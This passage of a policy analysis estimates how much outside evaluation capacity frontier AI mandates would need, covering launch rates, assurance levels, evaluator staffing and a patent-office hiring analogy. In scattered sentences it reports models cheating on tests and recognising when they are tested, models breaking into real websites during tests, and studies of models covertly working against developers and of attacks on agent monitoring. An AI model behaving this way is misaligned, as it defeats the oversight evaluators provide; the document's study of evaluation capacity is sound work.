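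These two companies alone therefore made at least 20 launches in a year, more than the 15 or so models that Kumar and Manning expect near the frontier worldwide. The two figures measure different things. Epoch AI counts a model and any versions made from it by further training as one model, but warns that some policies may count each version separately. Several of the 20 launches probably share a training run, and others may be of models too small to count as near the frontier. A forecaster who uses compute-based counts for a law that covers every launch will badly underestimate the work, especially once Google, xAI and Meta are included.

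Launches also come close together. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, and OpenAI (2026) dates GPT-6.1 Sol to the next day. Between 1 September and 7 October the two companies made at least six launches, three times their average rate for the year. The five teams in the earlier examples, each finishing one evaluation a month, could have completed about six evaluations in that time, leaving no capacity for other developers.

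Twenty launches scattered at random over a year would fairly often produce a stretch as busy as this one, so these dates don't prove that rivals respond to each other. Evaluators would face the same rush either way, so a simulation should include such stretches even if it treats release dates as independent.

Some launches don't need a full evaluation. Roughly half of Anthropic's 11 launches were cheaper companions to a stronger model, and Anthropic did less testing on some of these. It used only automated tests to check Haiku 5.5 for chemical and biological risks, and skipped the trials with human experts and participants because the model was not at the frontier. For Sonnet 5.5, it relied partly on its conclusions about Opus 5.5. Outside evaluators could save time in the same way, but they might miss an unusual ability. For example, Haiku 5.5 did better than two larger models, Opus 5 and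 Mythos 5.1, on part of one biology test.

### How much work each evaluation takes

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can give. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Problems it can detect | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
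|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a small number of months | Several versions of the model through an API, and limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| 2: moderate | Months, at least | Some of the model's internals, extensive documents, interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of favourable results | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
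| 3: high | Several years | All models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous | As level 3, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The dates for levels 3 and 4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon. In the same paper, Brundage and colleagues say that level 3 was at least very difficult at the time of writing and level 4 was infeasible. A law that required either level by a fixed date would rely on methods that might not exist by then.

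A level 1 audit covers one system, so the workload grows with the number of releases. A level 2 audit covers one or more systems and the company's broader practices, so a yearly audit of each company could be enough. At levels 3 and 4, auditing is effectively continuous, so each company occupies a team for as long as the mandate lasts. The main limit is then how many companies the available teams can cover, and queueing formulas for separate cases matter much less.

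These durations are expert judgements. Measurements of real evaluations are much scarcer. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first level 1 audits, but they found public reporting to be sparse overall. The documents that developers publish with new models often omit how an outside evaluation was done, and sometimes omit the evaluator's name. A mandate could provide the missing measurements with little extra work by requiring evaluators to record their start date, finish date and staff hours.

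Without those records, a forecaster can at least identify what makes an evaluation take longer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between confirming a developer's results and testing a model with the evaluator's own methods. Confirmation may be enough when a model is far from a dangerous capability threshold, while a model close to one may need both. Evaluators who repeat a developer's tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or near a threshold. The average evaluation could therefore take longer as models become more capable, even if the number of releases stays the same.

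### An estimate in person-years

Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a level 1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. If we assume that a person-year costs $300,000, including overheads and computing, a level 1 audit takes one to two person-years (four to eight person-quarters) and a level 2 audit at least 3.3 person-years. The high case below assumes $2 million for a level 2 audit, or 6.7 person-years.

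The low case has five companies and the high case has 15, the range that the chairs of the EU Code of Practice assumed. In the low case, each company has three models a year that need a level 1 audit. The total of 15 is close to Kumar and Manning's median near the frontier. In the high case, the average is four models per company, which allows for about ten each from Anthropic and OpenAI and three each from the other 13. Every company has one level 2 audit a year.

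| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 audits a year | 15 | 60 |
| Person-years per level 1 audit | 1 | 2 |
| **Level 1 total, person-years** | **15** | **120** |
| Level 2 audits a year | 5 | 15 |
| Person-years per level 2 audit | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| **Level 2 total, person-years** | **17** | **100** |

The two levels need similar numbers of staff, because level 2 audits are longer but fewer. If the law instead required a level 2 audit for every model in the table, the totals would rise to 50 and 400 person-years. What triggers an audit can therefore affect staffing as much as the audit's level does.

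Even the low case could be too high. A level 1 audit that takes one person-year over ten weeks needs about five people. If the same five people finished in three weeks, each audit would take 0.3 person-years, and the low total would fall from 15 person-years to about 4. All the totals leave out incidents, repeat evaluations and time staff spend waiting for access.

### How developers may respond

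All these counts assume that developers keep releasing models as they do now, but a mandate gives them reasons to change. For example, they could keep training runs just below a compute threshold. OpenAI describes GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's standard token prices. Training compute can't be inferred from token prices, and nothing suggests that OpenAI was avoiding a rule. But a developer that can get near-flagship performance from a smaller training run could sell a very capable model without reaching the threshold.

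Outsiders would struggle to detect this. Epoch AI estimated training computation from benchmark scores, and its estimates differed from the known values by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model estimated at 1.5 × 10^25 operations could easily be below the EU threshold.

A developer could also make many small updates instead of one large one, hoping that none would count as major. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 came ten weeks after Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.8 came six weeks after that, though again nothing suggests that Anthropic was trying to avoid evaluation. The EU Code of Practice limits this tactic. Its exception for similar models doesn't allow a comparison with a version that was itself excused from evaluation, so small changes can't build up indefinitely without one. A law that had developers compare each version only with the previous one would lack this protection.

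Developers could reduce evaluators' work by submitting a family of models together, such as the three versions of GPT-5.6. Evaluators would then negotiate access once and reuse some of their tests. The three cases would become one, which would take longer than any of the three but probably less time than all of them combined. A forecaster who lowered the number of cases without raising the time per case would underestimate the work.

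Companies may also keep a model out of a country that regulates it, as Kumar and Manning point out, or move its launch up to before the rule takes effect. Once the rule applies, a developer worried about queues could reserve an evaluator months ahead or submit an early version to secure a place. Reserving early gives evaluators time to plan, but submitting an early version is riskier because if the model changes much before release, the evaluators have to repeat part of the work, often just as other developers' finished models arrive.

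## How many evaluators there are and what limits them

The low case above requires about 32 person-years of evaluation a year, and the high case about 220. In late 2026, a few government bodies, non-profits and companies do this kind of work. Some publish staff numbers or budgets, but few publish both.

### Staff and budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is probably the largest evaluator. Its website lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in funding per financial year and priority access to computing power. Its job advert *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* shows that it was still recruiting in August 2026. Its staff include former OpenAI and Google employees, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), so it competes for staff with the companies whose models it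 tests.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. The government hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of the center's parent institute is now acting director. The story mentions other departures but gives no headcount.

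The federal government also has evaluators outside CAISI. Senator Budd's office (2026) noted in a letter to the White House that June's executive order gives the classified testing process to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency. The office also cited reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Other evaluators cannot build on unpublished results, so they probably duplicate some work.

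METR, an American non-profit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents. Its website lists 25 technical staff. It is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it a lot of free access to their models. It does not seem short of funds. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had estimated that each of METR's three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. At that rate, $71 million would pay for all three for more than four years.

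METR's output gives a rough idea of what a team of this size can do. Between March and early November 2026, it published about ten assessments of particular companies or models. Only two summarized pre-release evaluations, of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, while OpenAI and Anthropic made at least 20 launches in a year. The other assessments varied greatly in size. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes one that drew on access to the most capable internal models at four developers. For another, a single employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. If 25 people had worked only on these assessments for eight months, the average assessment would have taken about 1.7 person-years. The true average must be lower, because METR also does research.

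The EU AI Office has a small contract with METR for help with methods of assessing loss of control. A forecaster would still have to find out how many of the Office's own staff can run evaluations and which other contractors it uses.

| Body | Technical staff | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 | £66 million a year |
| CAISSI (US) | Unknown | $10 million a year |
| EU AI Office | Unknown | Unknown |
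| METR | At least 25 | About $71 million in commitments, raised over six months |
| Apollo Research | At least 6 | Unknown |
| Transluce | Unknown | Unknown |
| SecureBio, Goodfire, Accenture | Unknown | Accenture expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years |

The known figures add up to about 130 technical staff. If they spent half their time on evaluations, they would supply 65 person-years, which is twice the low case and less than a third of the high one.

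However, these people don't form a single pool, because British officials have no duty to evaluate models for an American or European mandate. Without them, the known total falls to about 31 people. Half of their time is about 15 person-years, which is enough only for the level 1 audits in the low case. The table has blanks, so the real supply is larger, and filling them in would improve a forecast more than refining the queueing formulas.

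### What an American testing centre would cost

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated in 2026 how much money CAISI would need to do the work that the federal AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigns to it. It found that the centre had about $15 million for the year, and estimated that a limited version of the centre would need $26 million and a fully equipped one $84 million.

The $15 million is a $10 million appropriation plus half of a $10 million loan spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The Associated Press figure of $10 million probably leaves out the loan, which was due to run out in September 2026.

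IFP built its estimate in four steps:

1. It sorted the centre's tasks into four groups. In the equipped version these cost $3.5 million for bringing experts into government, $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, $13.7 million for monitoring AI and running evaluations, and $10.2 million for sharing findings and working with industry and other countries.
2. It estimated the staff each group would need, after talking to people at leading evaluation organisations and comparing its numbers with bodies such as the UK institute.
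3. It priced each technical employee at about $350,000 a year. This is a salary of $195,200, near the top of the ordinary federal scale, multiplied by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employment.
4. It added one support employee for every six to ten technical staff and a further 10% for overheads. On top of that total it added 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing.

Working backwards through these percentages gives rough headcounts, support staff included.

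| Annual budget | What it represents | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Allocation reported in November 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | Funds available in fiscal year 2026 | 33 |
| $26 million | Limited centre: core tests of new models for the gravest risks, and basic standards | 57 |
| $84 million | Equipped centre: every task in the plan, with broader and more frequent tests | 185 |

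The president's budget request for 2027 was $27 million, close to the limited version. Officials drew up the request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the two models whose hacking abilities prompted IFP's paper.

The model has a serious gap as a guide to capacity because it starts from a list of tasks, not from the number of AI models due for evaluation or the work each one takes. Even in the equipped version, the $13.7 million for monitoring and running evaluations pays for fewer than 40 technical staff, and some of them would study foreign AI and threat reports instead of testing models. The equipped centre could therefore just about handle the low case of 32 person-years, but less than a fifth of the high case.

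Other assumptions may make IFP's estimate too low. IFP expects that most tests will run for many years before they need major updates, which would free the staff who built them to run them. Recent experience suggests that cyber tests need updating much sooner. The flat salary is too low for senior technical staff, as IFP acknowledges, though it is too high for administrators. IFP also assumes that other departments will help to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, so part of that cost would fall on their budgets. The estimate is for a fully staffed centre, and IFP doesn't say how long it would take to hire everyone.

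### Limits other than headcount

More staff won't help if evaluators lack time with the model or sufficient access to it. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers had only days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer capped how much they could use it.

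When evaluators share a developer's usage cap, adding more of them may not get evaluations done any faster. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes 6,000 test runs and the developer allows 1,000 runs a day in total. One evaluator would need six days. Three evaluators working at the same time would need 18 days each, and four would need 24. Hiring more people wouldn't shorten any of these times. For each developer, forecasters should calculate capacity from both staff time and the usage cap, and use the lower figure.

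Computing is also expensive. Testers told Axios that the cost of larger cyber tests was becoming prohibitive. Testing an AI agent adds to the cost because the evaluator has to test the model together with the software around it. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, called this costly in a talk covered by EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). IFP's 8% would give an equipped CAISI about $5.7 million a year for all its computing. Non-profits often rely on developers for computing, as METR does with its free model use, so a company can limit an evaluation by limiting how much it provides.

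Test material can cost more than the people who use it. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked to build a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying the flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1–2 million, which by IFP's figures would cover three to six technical employees for a year. The test would also become less useful as vendors fixed the flaws.

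Evaluators also need secure facilities to protect developers' secrets and contain the models. OpenAI described a test in which Irregular, an outside evaluator, had mistakenly connected the test environment to the internet. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real one. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A small organisation may have to stop evaluating while it rebuilds its systems after an incident.

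Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators get short testing windows and limited access because they depend on companies' goodwill: "you have to stay on their good side". A mandate could give evaluators a legal right to enough time and access. It would do less to lower the price of test material or relieve the shortage of secure facilities.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

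In September 2026, Anthropic committed to placing outside evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such team a month later. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their reports (also reported in Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can remove certain kinds of sensitive information. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

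| Evaluator | Company | Team and period | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Risk assessments across the company |
| METR | OpenAI | Unknown | Misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring systems |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models could covertly work against their developers |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
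| Goodfire | OpenAI | Unknown | The internal workings of models during training |

The argument for embedding evaluators is that a test just before release comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the July incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, happened well before there was a final model for outsiders to test. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model.

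The arrangement uses a lot of staff. The six people at Anthropic equal about a quarter of METR's listed technical staff. Keeping a team of six at each of five companies all year would take 30 person-years, and doing so at 15 companies would take 90. Such year-round teams would be close to the continuous auditing of the higher AI Assurance Levels.

It also divides the supply of evaluators among separate queues, which usually means longer waits than a single shared queue. A team based at Anthropic can't easily help when Google has a launch. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods, which may delay evaluators' moves between companies even after an assignment ends. But a team on site doesn't have to negotiate access for every model, and it can spread its work over the months of training instead of fitting it into the last weeks. The host company should therefore wait less for evaluations,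 and other companies may wait longer.

How much these teams can find out depends on the terms of their access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and pays for computing, but it doesn't pay Transluce. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised earlier.

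A developer that narrows an evaluation can waste the evaluator's scarce staff time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a plan for Apollo's team to spend two person-years on a pilot with OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this might prevent it from reaching a conclusion. A count of completed evaluations would include such a project even if it left its main question unanswered.

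Redactions cause a similar problem. Anthropic let METR publish the main conclusions of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Another evaluator who wanted to check those conclusions would need the same access and would have to repeat much of the work.

A strict independence rule could shrink the supply of evaluators further. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic to be a real check on it. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards for financial auditors. Friendships might not matter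 under the EU Code of Practice, but free use of a developer's models could count as operational dependence. If a regulator took that view, METR could lose its eligibility.

New money could make all these numbers out of date. In September, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. The combined total is at least $400 million a year, about five times the UK institute's budget, and would pay for over 1,100 people at IFP's rate. But these are expectations, and some of the money will surely go on things other than salaries. If Accenture hires from existing evaluators, it will partly move capacity instead of adding to it. Other developers will benefit only if Accenture's evaluators work for them too.

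### How far AI can do the work

AI can already do some of the testing. At the UK institute in May 2026, a reporter from The Star watched four experts try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave as one way to study how much AI speeds up research.

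Interpreting the results is harder to delegate. IFP notes that evaluators have to read through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to check, for example, whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was flawed. Better data may also be hard to interpret. In its study of research at Anthropic, METR found that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were quite unsure how to combine it.

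The time needed to interpret tests limits the gain from automation. Suppose running tests takes 60% of the staff time in an evaluation and interpreting them takes 40%. If AI cuts the time for running tests by nine-tenths, the whole evaluation takes 46% of the original time, so the same staff can do just over twice as many. But making tests quicker to run encourages evaluators to run more of them. If they run three times as many and interpret all of them with the same care, each evaluation takes 38% more staff time than it did before automation.

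One frontier developer dismissed Canal's worry about the price of unpublished software flaws, saying that its model could find new ones on the open internet. That would avoid the cost of buying flaws but could create a backlog. Each flaw would be in software that people use, so somebody would have to confirm it, report it and keep it secret until the software's maintainers fixed it. If a model found 50 plausible flaws a week and the evaluators could check only five, the backlog would grow by 45 a week.

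Evaluators who use AI to judge other models also have to choose which model to use. The strongest models usually belong to the companies under evaluation, and a weaker model may miss what a stronger one is doing. Chan told Axios that models are cheating more on tests and learning to recognise when they are being tested, which gives human experts more to check. Until evaluators publish measurements of how much time automation saves, a cautious forecast would reduce only the hours spent running tests and leave the hours of expert review unchanged.

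## Hiring and training delays: the US patent office

If AI doesn't shorten expert review, evaluation bodies can take on more work only by hiring, and recruits need time before they are useful. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has decades of records on this problem. It employs thousands of technical specialists to examine inventions and loses many of them soon after they start.

A patent examiner compares an application with earlier inventions and sends the applicant a first written verdict, called the first action. The two sides then exchange replies, and an applicant who runs out of replies can pay for another round by filing a request for continued examination. USPTO's *Patents data at a glance* explains that the office's main backlog figure includes only applications still waiting for a first action.

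### How the Patent Pendency Model works

USPTO's *Patent Pendency Model* is a spreadsheet that predicts the office's output, backlog and waiting times over seven years. The user enters five figures:

- the number of examiners hired each year;
- the attrition rate, which is the percentage of examiners who leave in a year;
- overtime, which USPTO estimates at 100 hours a year;
- the yearly percentage change in new applications, which comes from forecasts and consensus judgement;
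- any fall in the share of requests for continued examination.

In simplified form, the calculation then has five steps:

1. Add the year's hires to the existing staff and subtract the people who leave.
2. Multiply the number of examiners by the hours each one spends examining, and add overtime.
3. Divide the total by the hours a case takes, which gives the number of first actions and final decisions.
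4. Add new applications to last year's backlog and subtract first actions.
5. Work out the average time from filing to first action and from filing to final decision.

The model also calculates "backlog firepower", the ratio of first actions to new applications. At 110%, the backlog shrinks by 10% of the year's filings. When every examiner is busy, this ratio is the inverse of utilisation.

The second and third steps depend on how experienced the staff are. Examiners spent 72.9% of their time examining in fiscal year 2024, according to USPTO's *Patent Stats* (2025). That is about 1,516 of the 2,080 paid hours in a year of full-time federal work. *Hiring Efforts Are Not Sufficient to Reduce the Patent Application Backlog* (2007), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists the patent office's quotas. A mid-career examiner of data-processing inventions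 had 31.6 hours to complete a pair of tasks, such as a first action and a final decision. At that rate, an examiner could complete 48 pairs in 1,516 hours. A beginner had 45.1 hours per pair, enough time for only 34 a year. A forecaster who assumed that beginners work at the mid-career rate would overestimate their output by about 40%.

Overtime adds capacity without training. If the 100 hours are per examiner, the 8,599 examiners at the end of fiscal 2024 could add as much examining time as about 570 additional examiners.

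Hiring examiners increases the number of first responses to applications ("first actions") sooner than the number of final decisions. USPTO gives new examiners mostly new applications, and when an examiner leaves, the unfinished cases tend to go to senior colleagues. A new examiner therefore opens many cases before closing any, so the backlog of unexamined applications can shrink while applicants still wait as long for a final decision.

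Some applications also come back for further examination. Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* attributes a surge in these requests partly to the office's success in reducing the backlog of new applications. An AI evaluation body that hired heavily could have the same problem if recruits started many evaluations and a few senior staff struggled to review and sign the reports. Forecasts should therefore track evaluations started separately from evaluations finished.

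### Ten years of hiring with little growth

The table gives USPTO's staffing figures, which exclude design patent examiners. Fiscal years end in September, and attrition is departures as a percentage of year-end staff.

| Fiscal year | Hired | Left | Examiners at year end | Recruits who left within a year | Time spent examining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 340 | 485 (5.9%) | 8,255 | 29% | 73.1% |
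| 2016 | 277 | 372 (4.6%) | 8,160 | 31% | 72.7% |
| 2017 | 144 | 355 (4.5%) | 7,961 | 26% | 72.8% |
| 2018 | 381 | 339 (4.2%) | 8,009 | 33% | 72.2% |
| 2019 | 502 | 385 (4.7%) | 8,125 | 33% | 72.5% |
| 2020 | 506 | 374 (4.5%) | 8,233 | 31% | 71.6% |
| 2021 | 492 | 494 (6.0%) | 8,226 | 39% | 70.8% |
| 2022 | 625 | 632 (7.7%) | 8,204 | 40% | 72.6% |
| 2023 | 652 | 588 (7.1%) | 8,237 | 39% | 73.3% |
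| 2024 | 923 | 562 (6.5%) | 8,599 | — | 72.9% |

From fiscal 2021 to 2023, the office hired 1,769 examiners but had a net gain of only four. Nearly 40% of the recruits left within a year. At that rate, an office has to hire about 165 examiners to still have 100 of them a year later.

The shortage came partly from a bad forecast. The office expected filings to slow in 2020 and 2021 and reduced its hiring targets, but the slowdown was smaller and shorter than it had predicted, according to IPWatchdog's *Vidal Addresses USPTO’s ‘Inherited Backlog’* (2024).

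The backlog grew much faster than demand because each year's shortfall added to it. Between 2021 and 2024, new applications rose by about 3.7% and unexamined ones by about 21.7%, according to USPTO's *Improving patent inventory and pendency* (2025). USPTO's *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* shows that the backlog grew by almost 262,000 applications between 2020 and January 2025, or about 60,000 a year, which is roughly an eighth of annual filings. Closing that yearly gap by hiring alone would have required about 1,200 additional productive examiners.

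The next table shows the backlog and the average waits. Most figures up to 2020 come from *Written Testimony of David J. Kappos* (Kappos, 2026), by a former director of the office. Most later figures come from the office itself and from *Statement of John A. Squires* (Squires, 2026), by the current director.

| Date | Unexamined applications | Months to first action | Months to final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
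| Fiscal 2011 | 669,625 | 28.0 | 33.7 |
| Fiscal 2018 | 522,149 | — | — |
| Fiscal 2019 | — | 14.7 | — |
| Fiscal 2020 | 576,103 | 14.8 | 23.3 |
| Fiscal 2024 | About 794,000 | 19.9 | — |
| January 2025 | 837,928 | 20.5 | 26.2 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 788,229 | 22.6 | — |
| February 2026 | — | 22.2 | 27.9 |
| April 2026 | 776,995 | — | — |
| August 2026 | About 756,000 | — | About 29 |

During 2025 the backlog fell but the average wait for a first action rose. *USPTO update eleven months into the new administration* (2025), by the law firm Sughrue, reports that the backlog at the end of the fiscal year was only slightly smaller than a year earlier. Squires attributes the longer waits to a campaign to clear the 80,000 oldest applications. The office calculates the average only from cases that have just received a first action, so old cases raise it only when an examiner reaches them. Suppose an office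 examines 80 cases that have waited 18 months and 20 that have waited 40. The average wait is 22.4 months, but it would have been 18 without the old cases.

Squires expected the rise to be temporary. Kappos later reported an average wait of 20.8 months for a first action in fiscal 2026 up to July, which fits that prediction. For a new applicant, the size of the backlog is a better guide to the wait, and in August 2026 it was equal to about 19 months of filings.

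### More output from the same examiners

The USPTO achieved much of this reduction with people it had already trained. According to the financial report, the office cut activities other than examination by 75% and moved nearly 66 former examiners back to examining. A new bonus scheme accounted for 22,517 new applications in fiscal 2025, equal to almost half the fall in the backlog between January and September.

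Examiners spent 8.5% of their time in 2024 on training, meetings and special projects. If the office cut three-quarters of that, examining time would rise by about 9%, equivalent to adding 750 examiners immediately. But some of the saving comes from less training, which could make examiners less productive later.

GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, an audit published in November 2026, warns that higher quotas and less training could keep attrition high and reduce the quality of examination. It puts attrition at 7.6% in fiscal 2025 and in the year to August 2026, compared with 2.9% in 2020. USPTO's counts imply 4.5% for 2020 and already 7.7% for 2022, so the two agencies probably define attrition differently.

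The patent office wants fewer than 599,000 unexamined applications. GAO concludes that it is unlikely to meet that goal before 2031 unless attrition falls. The backlog fell by about 2,900 a month between September 2025 and August 2026, and at that pace it would reach 599,000 in early 2031.

### Hiring freezes

The USPTO is funded by fees from applicants, but that hasn't always protected its hiring. In the 2009 downturn, its fee income fell and it had no meaningful reserve. Kappos, then its director, recalls that the office froze hiring, suspended training and cut overtime. By May 2010, it had lost 127 examiners that fiscal year and hired nine replacements.

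The patent office had already hired more than 500 examiners when it published *Patent pendency goals* early in fiscal year 2025, but it hired only 800 in the whole year. A government-wide hiring freeze that began in January, rather than a lack of money, probably explains much of the slowdown.

According to Robertson's (2025) *USPTO seeks to add more than 1,000 examiners in FY26 budget proposal*, USPTO had an exemption by July. USPTO's *Congressional Budget justifications* give a target of 1,500 new patent examiners for fiscal 2026. The same plan eliminated 265 other jobs after early retirements and voluntary departures. In April 2026, about halfway through the fiscal year, USPTO (2026) said it was about halfway to its hiring goal.

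A government body that evaluates AI could face either kind of freeze, so a forecast should include a scenario in which hiring stops for six months or a year. Staff would keep leaving during that time, and the people hired afterwards would still need training.

### Training limits and the 2007 audit

GAO's 2007 audit found that USPTO based its hiring targets on how many recruits it could pay for, train and supervise. Before 2002, USPTO had based them on expected applications and the backlog, but it abandoned that method because it could no longer train and supervise as many people as the workload required.

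Supervision limited hiring because a new examiner could search for earlier inventions but couldn't approve or reject an application alone. The office aimed for about one supervisor for every 12 examiners. Training places also limited hiring. In 2004 the office ran about 28 courses of two or three weeks, each for about 16 people, for a total of roughly 450 places. In 2006 it opened an eight-month academy with room for 1,200 recruits a year.

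Graduates of the academy were still far from full output, since GAO reported that examiners need four to six years on the job to become fully proficient. AI evaluators may also finish training long before they reach full output, so a forecast should treat the two dates separately.

Between 2002 and 2006, the office hired 3,672 examiners, but 1,643 left the agency and 385 moved to other jobs within it. The number of examiners therefore grew by only 1,644. About 70% of those who left had less than five years' experience, and about a third were in their first year. Each departure wasted some of the time that senior examiners had spent teaching.

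USPTO projected that hiring would not clear the backlog. With 1,200 recruits a year, it expected more than 1.3 million unexamined applications by the end of fiscal 2011. Even with 2,000 a year, it expected the backlog to grow by about 260,000, to 953,643. The actual backlog was far lower, at 669,625, but the office did face the limits on training and supervision that GAO described.

Managers and examiners disagreed about why examiners left. Managers cited personal reasons, such as a poor fit with the job or a spouse's move to another city. In GAO's survey, 67% of examiners cited production quotas as one of the main reasons they would consider leaving, and 70% had worked unpaid overtime in the past year to meet the quotas.

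This disagreement affects how to use the Patent Pendency Model, because the user enters the attrition rate and the output assumptions separately. If the examiners were right, higher quotas would raise output this year and attrition in later years. A forecaster who raised the output assumptions but left the attrition rate unchanged would be too optimistic.

### An example with 60 AI evaluators

Suppose 60 trained evaluators work full time and each evaluation takes four person-quarters, so they can finish 15 evaluations a quarter. A new mandate then raises demand from 12 evaluations a quarter to 20.

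The evaluation body hires 40 recruits on the day the mandate begins. They train for a year and complete no evaluations in that time, and teaching them occupies 10 trained evaluators full-time. The remaining 50 can finish 12.5 evaluations a quarter, so the backlog grows by 7.5 a quarter and reaches 30 after a year. Without any hiring, it would have grown by 5 a quarter and reached 20.

After training, the body has 100 evaluators and can finish 25 evaluations a quarter. The backlog then falls by five a quarter and clears in six quarters, two and a half years after the mandate began. Hiring keeps the backlog larger than it would otherwise have been until a quarter after training ends, so a manager who judged the plan at the end of its first year would conclude that it had failed.

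| Plan | Backlog after one year | When the backlog clears |
|---|---|---|
| No hiring | 20 | Never |
| 40 recruits start with the mandate | 30 | After 2.5 years |
| 20 recruits start with the mandate and 20 a year later | 25 | After 3.5 years |
| 40 recruits start with the mandate but work at half speed in their second year | 30 | After 3.5 years |
| 40 recruits start with the mandate but 16 leave when training ends | 30 | After 8.5 years |
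| 40 recruits start a year before the mandate | 0 | No backlog forms |

Departures make the greatest difference. If 16 of the 40 recruits leave, which is close to the patent office's recent first-year rate, capacity after training is 21 evaluations a quarter instead of 25, and the backlog falls by only one a quarter. If four of the original 60 evaluators also leave, capacity is 20 and the backlog never clears.

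Hiring the same 40 people a year earlier avoids the backlog. During their training, the other 50 evaluators can finish 12.5 evaluations a quarter and receive 12. Because these are averages and utilisation is 96%, some developers would wait a long time when several models arrived together. But by the time the mandate begins, capacity is 25 evaluations a quarter and utilisation is 80%.

The extra year would cost about $14 million at the Institute for Progress's rate of $350,000 a person. If lawmakers then postponed the mandate, as the EU did with its rules for high-risk AI, the recruits would have less to do in the meantime. USPTO used to settle its hiring estimate about 18 months before the hiring year. On that schedule, an AI body would need to set its hiring target two and a half years before the mandate began.

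If developers may release models without waiting for evaluation, the shortfall leads to missed evaluations. In the first year, 30 of the 80 models due would go unevaluated if the body hired on the first day, compared with 20 if it hired no one. The larger staff could evaluate the missed models later only if the law required evaluations after release. This gives lawmakers a strong reason to pay for recruitment before evaluations become mandatory, or to begin with fewer models and add more as recruits finish training.

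### How AI evaluators differ from patent examiners

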